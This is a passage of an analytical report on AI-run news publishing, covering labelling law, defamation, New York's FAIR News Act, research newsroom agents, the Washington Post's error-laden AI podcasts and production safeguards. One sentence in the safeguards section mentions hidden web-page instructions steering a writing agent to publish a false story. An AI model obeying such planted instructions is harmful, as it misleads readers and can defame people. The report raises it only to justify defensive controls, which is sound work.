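The exception could still help an editor who wants to review drafts properly. If a manager gives her 100 drafts to approve in an afternoon, she can now reply that if she rushes the approvals, the outlet would break the law unless it labels the stories.

The third publisher writes the rules, chooses the verifier and reads nothing before publication, as Emilio Salmeri does at Redazione Zero. The Act does not ban him from publishing a story he hasn't read, but he has to label it, however good his rules are. Readers can learn from the label that AI wrote the story, but not whether the tax rate in it is right.

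The label has to be easy to notice when the reader first sees the text, so a sentence in the terms of use would not be enough. The complaints about We-News, the Italian site whose bylines named "editorial AI agents", came in July, before the rule applied. A site that relied on such bylines now would have to show that ordinary readers understood them, and Grasso and Fanpage.it disagreed about whether they did.

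Ryan Merket reads some of RuntimeWire's stories after publication, which is too late for the exception to apply. Even if he reads a story an hour later and finds nothing wrong, readers in that first hour saw a text that nobody had reviewed.

### Defamation

A label does not protect an outlet from a claim for defamation, which is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The details vary between countries, but the publisher is generally liable for the statement whether a reporter or a program wrote it. The injured person can't sue the program because it is not a legal person.

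In England, a claimant has to show that the statement caused serious harm to her reputation or is likely to. The publisher then has to prove that the statement was true. The council leader would not have to prove that anyone at the Harnby site knew it was false, so the owner could not defend himself simply by saying that he had not read it.

The owner may lose a defence to a defamation claim because he did not read the story. The Defamation Act 2013 protects a publisher who reasonably believed that publishing a statement on a matter of public interest was in the public interest. The owner was asleep when the story came out, so he had no belief about it. He could argue that he reasonably believed in the rules that produced it, but a court might not accept this in place of a belief about the story itself.

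American law puts more weight on what the publisher knew. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That state of mind must belong to the people responsible for the publication. If nobody read the story, the council leader may find this harder to prove than if an editor had read it and ignored a warning. The law could therefore favour a publisher that chose not to review the story.

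That advantage has limits, because courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as recklessness. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, and could argue that letting software publish a criminal accusation that no one has read is negligent. The outlet's own log could also hurt its defense. If the log showed that the verifier had held two earlier stories for confusing people with the same name, a lawyer would ask why the owner had not changed the rules.

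In 2024 the regional court in Kiel, Germany, rejected the argument that automation removes responsibility. A business-information site's software had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets, and the site said the process was fully automated. The court held the site directly responsible because it had deliberately used the software and presented the results as its own content. The claim concerned a company's business reputation rather than a news article, but the Harnby owner would be in much the same position.

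In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia ruled in favour of OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that the chatbot could make mistakes, soon found that the claim was wrong and did not publish it. A news site would struggle to use the same defence if thousands of people had read its story as checked fact.

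### New York's bill

New York legislators considered a direct requirement for human review and then dropped it. State senator Patricia Fahy and assemblywoman Nily Rozic introduced the FAIR News Act in February 2026. An early version would have required a human employee with editorial control to review AI-created news items before publication, according to a New York State Senate announcement.

The version of the FAIR News Act that passed in June deals only with labels, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). News organisations would have to label content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by AI if people in New York can access it. The duty seems to depend on how much of the item AI created, not on whether anyone read it. If so, an outlet whose editor had checked every sentence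 of an AI draft would have to label the item in New York but not in the EU.

The Senate passed the bill by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto it, and she appears to have done neither as of late November. If she signs, the law will take effect 60 days later.

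That month she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that AI output may be inaccurate. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) quotes her objection to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that might present constitutional problems. She was concerned that the rule would also cover artistic and expressive work. The FAIR News Act is narrower, so the veto is weak evidence of what she will do with it. She has also signed a law that makes advertisers label AI-generated performers.

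Jon Schleuss, the president of the NewsGuild union, supports the bill because newsrooms can now change their AI guidelines at will and nobody can enforce them. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects that the bill would force news organisations to publish the state's preferred message. He also worries about the penalties, since a court could halt publication of unlabelled material as well as fine the outlet. A government that disliked a newspaper could try to use this power against it.

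Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, sees a practical problem with the word "substantially", because an outlet may not know whether using AI to research or heavily edit an article would count. Fully automated outlets would have less trouble, since an agent that writes a whole article has clearly composed a substantial part of it. Deciding what counts would mostly fall to newsrooms where people and AI share the writing.

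Even if Hochul signs the bill, it will not give anyone the job of stopping the false story about the Harnby council leader. The dropped clause would have done that, but it would also have let the state decide how a newsroom edits, an even greater intrusion than the one Rottman objects to.

### Contracts and bylines

Unions have had more success making human review enforceable through contracts. Politico's agreement with its journalists required human oversight when the company used AI to gather news, and 60 days' notice of new technology that would materially affect their jobs. An arbitrator agreed with the union that the company had broken these promises when it put unedited AI summaries on its homepage.

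Two months' notice is a long wait for a publisher when a new model may come out in the meantime. But the summaries damaged Politico's reputation, and its journalists shared in that damage without having had a chance to correct the text.

Unlike a newsroom policy, a contract of this kind lets staff take a breach to an arbitrator. A reader misled by a summary can't do this. Such a contract is also no use at an outlet like Redazione Zero, which has no journalists to sign one.

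McClatchy, which owns the Miami Herald and The Kansas City Star, uses AI to repackage stories it has already published, according to Straight Arrow News' *These newspapers are using reporters’ names on AI-written articles*, which relies on reporting by TheWrap. The new versions carry the original reporter's byline. In a dispute over these bylines, unions at the Herald, the Star and The Sacramento Bee have filed grievances, and some journalists have reportedly withheld their bylines from stories in protest.

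Eric Nelson, McClatchy's vice president of local news, defended the tool by saying, "We need more stories, and we need more inventory." He also warned that "defiant" journalists would fall behind. His first remark is a reason to produce more articles, but not a reason to put a reporter's name on a version she didn't write.

McClatchy could make a better case for the bylines. The reporter found the facts, and an unsigned version would deny her credit. But readers also use a byline to decide whom to blame. If the AI changes "police questioned the mayor's brother" to "police arrested the mayor's brother", the brother will phone the reporter, who may never have seen the new sentence. She would have a good argument that the mistake was not hers, but she would still have to defend herself to him and possibly to his lawyer.

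A more accurate credit would name the reporter for the original article, say that AI rewrote it and name the editor who approved the new version. If nobody approved it, the credit should name the company. Merket's practice at RuntimeWire is fairer than McClatchy's in this respect, because he puts his own name on unread stories.

### Whether accepting the consequences is enough

Merket and Salmeri both told Kahn that they answer for whatever their systems publish. Anyone harmed by an item therefore has someone to complain to, which is not true of many automated sites. The objection is that taking responsibility for items without reviewing them doesn't prevent the harm. The council leader would much rather the Harnby site had not called her a fraud suspect than receive an apology from its owner.

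The objection is too strong as a general claim. People who expect to answer for mistakes often take precautions, and Salmeri seems to have done so. Redazione Zero's ban on court reporting would have kept the fraud story out. Merket has his agents check for legal risk before they publish without him. A publisher who felt no responsibility might not have taken either measure.

But a publisher who takes precautions only to protect himself may take fewer than the harm justifies. Suppose that one item in 2,000 defames somebody and causes a loss of £50,000. Having an editor read an item costs £10 and catches 60 per cent of such errors. Reading then prevents an average of £15 of harm per item, so it is worth the cost. But if only one victim in five sues and recovers the loss, reading saves the publisher £3 per item, and he will be tempted to skip it.

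If all the defamatory items are among the tenth of stories that accuse someone of something, reading each of those stories costs the publisher £10 and saves £30. Accepting the consequences could therefore be enough to make a publisher read the accusations, even if it gives him no reason to read the other stories. These figures are invented. A publisher who underestimates the risk may not read the accusations either.

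The argument also assumes that the owner of the Harnby site can pay. If he has £5,000 in the bank, he can sincerely accept responsibility for a £50,000 loss and still leave the council leader to bear most of it. Some errors, such as a wrong tax rate, will probably never cost him anything. Fear of liability gives him no reason to check that figure, so he would have to check it because he thought it was part of his job.

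EU media law suggests a stricter idea of responsibility than the founders'. The European Media Freedom Act defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection and organisation of what an outlet publishes, whether or not the publisher is legally liable. The European Commission wants the term in Article 50 interpreted in line with this definition. The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks editorial control brings legal responsibility, but a publisher can also accept liability for a story without having had any control over it.

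Salmeri could reply that he controls the selection through his charter and his choice of agents. For most stories that is a reasonable answer, since an editor-in-chief at a large newspaper also relies on rules and other people's judgement. But those people can notice that a story looks wrong and phone the editor-in-chief before it goes out. At Redazione Zero only another agent can stop a story before publication, and Salmeri can intervene only once readers can see it.

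A founder who wants to strengthen the promise could buy defamation insurance, so that an injured person has a realistic chance of being paid. The insurer would probably ask how the outlet handles accusations against named people, and it might charge less if a person read them before publication.

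## What separates a prototype from a production workflow

A prototype shows that a system can do something, even if its output isn't safe to publish. A production workflow routinely publishes to real readers, with assigned duties, monitoring and a way to stop it. Both can use the same agents, so one impressive article does little to distinguish them. An insurer would want to know whether the pipeline works as well on an ordinary Sunday as it did in a demonstration.

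### What research systems have tested

*AI-Press* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design in which some agents search for material and write a draft, while others review and rewrite it. Journalists can decide how many rounds of revision a draft gets, but Liu and colleagues kept people out of the test to avoid human influence on the results. The system wrote articles from summaries of 300 published pieces, and GPT-4o scored them. It marked news articles for comprehensiveness, depth, objectivity, importance and readability, but not for accuracy, so an article that misreported a budget vote could still have scored well.

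*Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can find the background to a story. Its benchmark, NEWSAGENT, contains 6,237 examples made from BBC and Associated Press articles. In each example, an agent receives the headline, the date and first-hand material such as quotations. It then searches an archive of earlier coverage, adds or removes passages, and turns the result into an article.

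The agents mostly chose different background from the journalists. GPT-4o, which matched the journalists' choices best overall, found an average of 29 per cent of the passages they had used. Chien and colleagues point out that a different choice can be just as good. It is more worrying for a newsroom that no agent ever removed a passage it had added, because such an agent may leave in a figure that a later source contradicts. However, the experiment gave the agents little reason to distrust anything, since the whole archive came from two reputable news organisations.

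GPT-4 then compared the finished articles in pairs, and the journalists' articles did not have the highest win rate. In a separate check, GPT-4's choices had matched those of human judges on 72 per cent of pairs, so they are only a rough guide. GPT-4 may also favour padding. For example, an AI article about the footballer Kirsty Maclean joining Liverpool mentioned "her growing reputation as a talent capable of thriving in high-pressure environments", an assessment not found in the BBC's report.

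Sahnan and colleagues asked professionals to judge QRAFT, their system for writing fact-checking articles. A person first supplies the claim, the verdict and the evidence, so QRAFT does not decide whether the claim is true. One agent plans the article and another writes it. A third acts as editor, asking the writing agent ten questions about unclear passages and then listing changes. This review can be repeated up to five times. In a test on 1,227 claims, the simulated review cut the share of cited links that were not in the evidence from 3.51 to 1.29 per cent.

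Professional fact-checkers rated articles about 12 climate claims without knowing who or what had written them. They gave QRAFT's articles 3.25 out of 5 for publishability, barely more than the 3.16 for articles from a single request to GPT-4o-mini. Articles by human experts scored 4.83. The fact-checkers said a complete QRAFT draft would not save them much time, though it could suggest a structure.

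The QRAFT results are also a reason not to let an AI judge approve a pipeline. On the larger set of claims, an AI judge rated QRAFT's presentation of evidence well above that of the single request (4.56 to 4.11). The fact-checkers, who rated only 12 claims, put QRAFT slightly below it (3.45 to 3.62). Their small preference could be chance, but they did not see the improvement the AI judge found.

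The most elaborate of these systems is Data2Story, which Lin and colleagues presented in June 2026. It uses agents in seven roles to turn a dataset into an illustrated web article. The Detective searches the web for context, the Analyst runs calculations, and the Editor decides which findings should lead. The Designer makes charts and pictures, and the Programmer builds the page. The Auditor looks for broken charts and overlapping text rather than false claims. The Inspector links each sentence or chart to the line of code or web page behind it.

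Lin and colleagues ran Data2Story on 18 datasets that people had already written about for The Economist, The Pudding (a visual-essay site) or TidyTuesday (a community data project). They recruited 53 people online, and each rated one AI article and its human counterpart without being told which was which. Thirty-nine preferred the AI article, 13 preferred the human one and one had no preference. Data2Story's biggest lead was in transparency about data and methods. Its ratings were about the same as those of The Pudding's articles.

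These readers could judge whether an article seemed clear and well sourced, but most could not have known whether it was right. In 14 of the 18 cases, the AI article also cited the human article it was judged against, which is help the system would not get with a new story.

An AI checker could trace 93 per cent of the claims in Data2Story's articles to code or a source, compared with 25 per cent for the human-written articles. The human articles rarely came with full code, and the checker received the Inspector's records only for Data2Story. A traceable claim can still be false, so the wrong Harnby tax rate would pass this test.

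Data2Story's articles covered only about half of the claims in the human-written ones. In a story about repair cafés, the human reporter used expert testimony to argue that manufacturers make their products hard to mend. Data2Story could rank which products the cafés managed to repair, but nothing in its data explained why. The Inspector's notes may also distract some busy editors. Two-thirds of the participants found the notes helpful, but a quarter found them distracting. Lin and colleagues ran the system without human intervention and left tests with journalists for later.

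TeleFlash came closest to a newsroom. For *How can AI agents support journalists' work?*, Maltezos, Kyrychenko and Knuutila (2025) first interviewed 12 journalists, most of whom covered the war in Ukraine. The journalists wanted help with the volume of posts on Telegram but insisted on links to the originals. TeleFlash therefore collected posts from more than 170 channels every morning, filtered them by keyword and sent a linked summary to Slack.

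Maltezos and colleagues invited more than 30 journalists to try TeleFlash, and 11 joined. Some took weeks, and several were not used to Slack. The researchers could see that people were opening the reports, but they received no comments through the feedback channels or a survey. Somebody did notice that one summary mistakenly treated one person as two, but the lack of comments was not evidence that the other summaries were accurate. Telegram war channels are also likely to carry deliberate falsehoods, and TeleFlash could not assess whether a source was credible.

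None of the five studies counted corrections, how often editors overruled the system, or how many of those overrides were right. None measured how many hours reviewers would need for each day's output, although the fact-checkers' comments on QRAFT suggest that the time saved may be small. None planted false sources to see what got through, or followed a system through months of changing models and news. These questions were mostly outside the studies' aims, but a publisher who wants to run such a system every day still has to answer them.

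### The Washington Post's podcasts

The Washington Post had more relevant evidence about its own AI product because staff had tested it before release. Chappell (2025), in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*, describes how the Post's December 2025 podcasts worked. One language model turned a Post article into a short script, and a second checked the script for accuracy. Software then joined the scripts, and a synthetic voice read them. Listeners could change the topics and hosts, so two people might hear different episodes, and editors could hardly listen to every version.

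In the internal tests, newsroom staff judged whether each script was publishable, and at least 68 per cent failed in every round. The figures come from a review that somebody shared with Tani. In statements to him and to TheWrap, the Post defended the release but did not dispute the figures. Even if staff were overcautious in half the failures in the best round, a third of the scripts would still have been unfit to publish. If the second model was already checking scripts at that stage, the testers were counting the errors it had missed.

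The Washington Post's product team had an algorithm that scored the podcasts for accuracy, attribution, tone of voice and how engaging they were, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*. If the algorithm combined these into one score, an engaging episode with an invented quotation could have scored higher than a dull but accurate one. Accuracy needs its own minimum score that the other measures can't offset.

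The Post announced the podcasts to staff on 10 December. Less than 48 hours after the release, Tani (2025) reported in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that staff had found invented quotations, mispronunciations, and commentary that presented a source's opinion as the Post's position. Listeners would have had little reason to suspect the quotations or the commentary.

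A spokesperson replied that digital products go through design, prototyping and then a beta, or public trial, and that the company launches them only if they prove "successful for the customer". This is a reasonable way to develop many products, because real users find faults that testers don't think of. The Post also told listeners that the podcasts were unfinished.

The Post already knew about the main fault, and a public trial is better suited to finding unknown problems than to dealing with known ones. Success with customers is also a weak test of accuracy, because people can enjoy an episode without realising that a quote in it is invented. A note in the app advised listeners to "verify information" against the original articles, but the Post hoped to attract younger people who listen on the go, and checking articles is hard while running or driving.

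The Washington Post Guild, which represents newsroom staff, pointed out that the paper corrects errors in its stories and asked why it should support technology held to a lower standard. Personalised audio would make errors hard to correct to the usual standard, because to correct an invented quotation properly, the Post would have to know which episodes contained it and who had played them.

The Post could have tried the podcasts on its own staff first, or offered the public a few episodes from scripts that an editor had approved. The second option would have sacrificed most of the personalisation, which a product executive at a rival publisher told Tani users often ask for. But users would probably still have wanted it a few months later, when the Post might have had a lower failure rate.

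### What routine publishing adds

A demonstration needs to work only once, with its developers watching, but a system that publishes every day has to keep working through software updates, crashes and staff holidays. Each safeguard below addresses one way routine publishing can go wrong.

| Safeguard | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Separate permission to publish | A writing agent puts an unchecked draft online |
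| Audit trail | Nobody can work out why an error got through |
| Fixed versions of models and prompts | A supplier's update changes the verifier's verdicts unnoticed |
| Tests on past errors | A new prompt brings back a mistake that staff had fixed |
| Hold when a component fails | A verifier crashes and every draft goes through |
| Stop control | The pipeline keeps publishing while staff look for a fault |
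| Staged release | A new fault reaches the whole audience on the first day |
| Sampling | Accuracy slowly declines and no reader complains |
| Incident owner | Everyone assumes that somebody else is handling the error |

Only a separate program should have permission to publish, and the writing agent should not have the password. The program publishes a text only if it exactly matches a version that the verifier passed or an authorised person released. This also limits the damage if a web page contains hidden instructions for the writing agent to publish a false story, because the agent might write the story but could not put it online.

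An audit trail records sources, drafts, checks, overrides and approvals so that somebody can later reconstruct a decision. It needs to include the version of every model and prompt. Without those versions, an engineer investigating in June why an April story gave the wrong tax rate may test the current verifier, find that it catches the error, and never learn that the April verifier missed it.

A supplier may update a model without changing its name, so an outlet that wants to keep using the same version should ask for a dated one where one is available. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, and an outlet that postpones every update may have to make a big change at short notice. It is safer to test the replacement while the old version is still running.

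For those tests, the outlet can keep a file of its past errors with the sources the pipeline had at the time. The Harnby site's file would include the outdated budget papers and the court listing for a woman with the council leader's name. Before any change to a model, prompt or threshold goes live, software runs the whole file through the new version. A pass means only that the known mistakes have not returned. Engineers may adjust a prompt until it handles these cases, so the outlet should hold some back for a final check.

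The rule for failed components depends on a small programming detail. Suppose the verifier returns a list of objections, and the gate releases any draft whose list is empty. If the verifier crashes and returns nothing, the gate may release the draft as if it had no faults. The gate should require an explicit pass for the exact text and hold the draft if it doesn't receive one. A site can test this by switching the verifier off for a minute and checking that nothing goes out.

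The stop control has to cover every publishing channel. If an engineer stops new web pages but forgets the newsletter, the 7 a.m. email will still carry a false story. The night editor should be able to use the control without understanding the software, and staff should practise with it. Restarting should be harder than stopping, because whoever restarts the pipeline needs to know that somebody has found the cause of the problem.

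Business Insider offers a rough example of staged release. Tani reports that its new AI tool had produced fewer than a dozen published stories by 11 December 2025, one of which included a minor correction. That is too few to establish an error rate, but the site could easily have reread them all after finding a mistake. A fault at this stage also does less damage than it would in hundreds of stories.

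Sampling is the most demanding safeguard for a small outlet because it takes up a person's time every month. The incident owner's role takes no time until something goes wrong, but that person needs the authority to stop the pipeline, search for similar errors and tell readers.

Some organisations, such as Factchequeado, already do parts of this. Factchequeado evaluates its chatbot every fortnight, and its supplier's contract includes tests. These checks complement each other because the supplier may notice a technical fault first, while Factchequeado knows better which answers would mislead its audience. But a fortnight is a long gap for a busy news pipeline. At 21 items a day, a fault that began just after one evaluation could affect 294 items before the next.

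The BBC has a responsible-AI team. A one-person site can't have one, but it can write down who may stop the system, which past errors it tests for and when it last ran those tests.

### A release test for one kind of story

An outlet can test whether its pipeline is ready for one narrow class of items and keep requiring an editor's approval for the rest. Suppose the Harnby site wants to publish road closures automatically. The class covers notices from the council's official feed that give a road, a reason and the dates. A notice that mentions a crime, a death or a named person still goes to an editor.

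Before the trial starts, the editor writes down the limits. The false-pass rate in the trial must be no more than about 1 per cent, and the verifier may hold no more than 10 per cent of sound drafts. She also defines what counts as a material error, such as a wrong road or date. If she waited for the results, she might be tempted to call a wrong date a minor slip.

During the trial, the pipeline writes and checks its notices but has no permission to publish them. Editors keep producing the site's real notices without looking at the AI drafts. A journalist who has not seen the verifier's verdicts then compares every AI draft with the council's records. The editors' notices are a useful comparison because they will contain some mistakes too.

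Suppose the pipeline writes 360 drafts, of which the verifier passes 300 and holds 60. The journalist finds no material errors in the 300 and judges 30 of the 60 held drafts sound. The verifier has therefore held 30 of 330 sound drafts, or 9 per cent, which is just within the limit.

If a trial finds no errors in 300 passed items, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate of false passes is *p* and errors occur independently, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1 per cent, this is about 0.049, so a pipeline that gets one item in 100 wrong would still produce a clean trial about one time in 20. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of items, so showing a rate below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 items without an error.

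At four notices a day, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean about 15 wrong closures a year. The editor may accept this if the site corrects the errors quickly and would otherwise publish no notices. She should not accept the same rate for stories that accuse people of crimes.

The calculation also assumes that the journalist finds every error. If she finds only 60 per cent of them, a clean trial is compatible with a true error rate of about 1.7 per cent. The result also may not hold on a night of floods, when the council may issue and withdraw notices within an hour. At four passed items a day, the trial would last 75 days, so it might include such a night.

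A strict limit will sometimes reject a good pipeline. Even if the true error rate is only 0.2 per cent, 300 items have a 45 per cent chance of including at least one error. The editor could plan a longer trial, with 473 passed items and no more than one error, which supports the same limit of about 1 per cent. The good pipeline would then pass about three-quarters of the time. She has to choose this design in advance, because if she repeats the 300-item trial until one has no errors, a bad pipeline will eventually pass.

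Rejecting a very bad system takes much less work. At the failure rates in the Post's internal tests, a sample of ten scripts would have contained about seven failures, enough to show the problem without reviewing 300.

If the road closures pass the trial, the site can publish them automatically during office hours for the first month, when somebody is available to use the stop control. It should keep checking a sample of them, and repeat the trial if it changes the model or the source. The editor names an owner and a deputy for held notices. If the owner leaves, the site goes back to approving every closure until it names a replacement.
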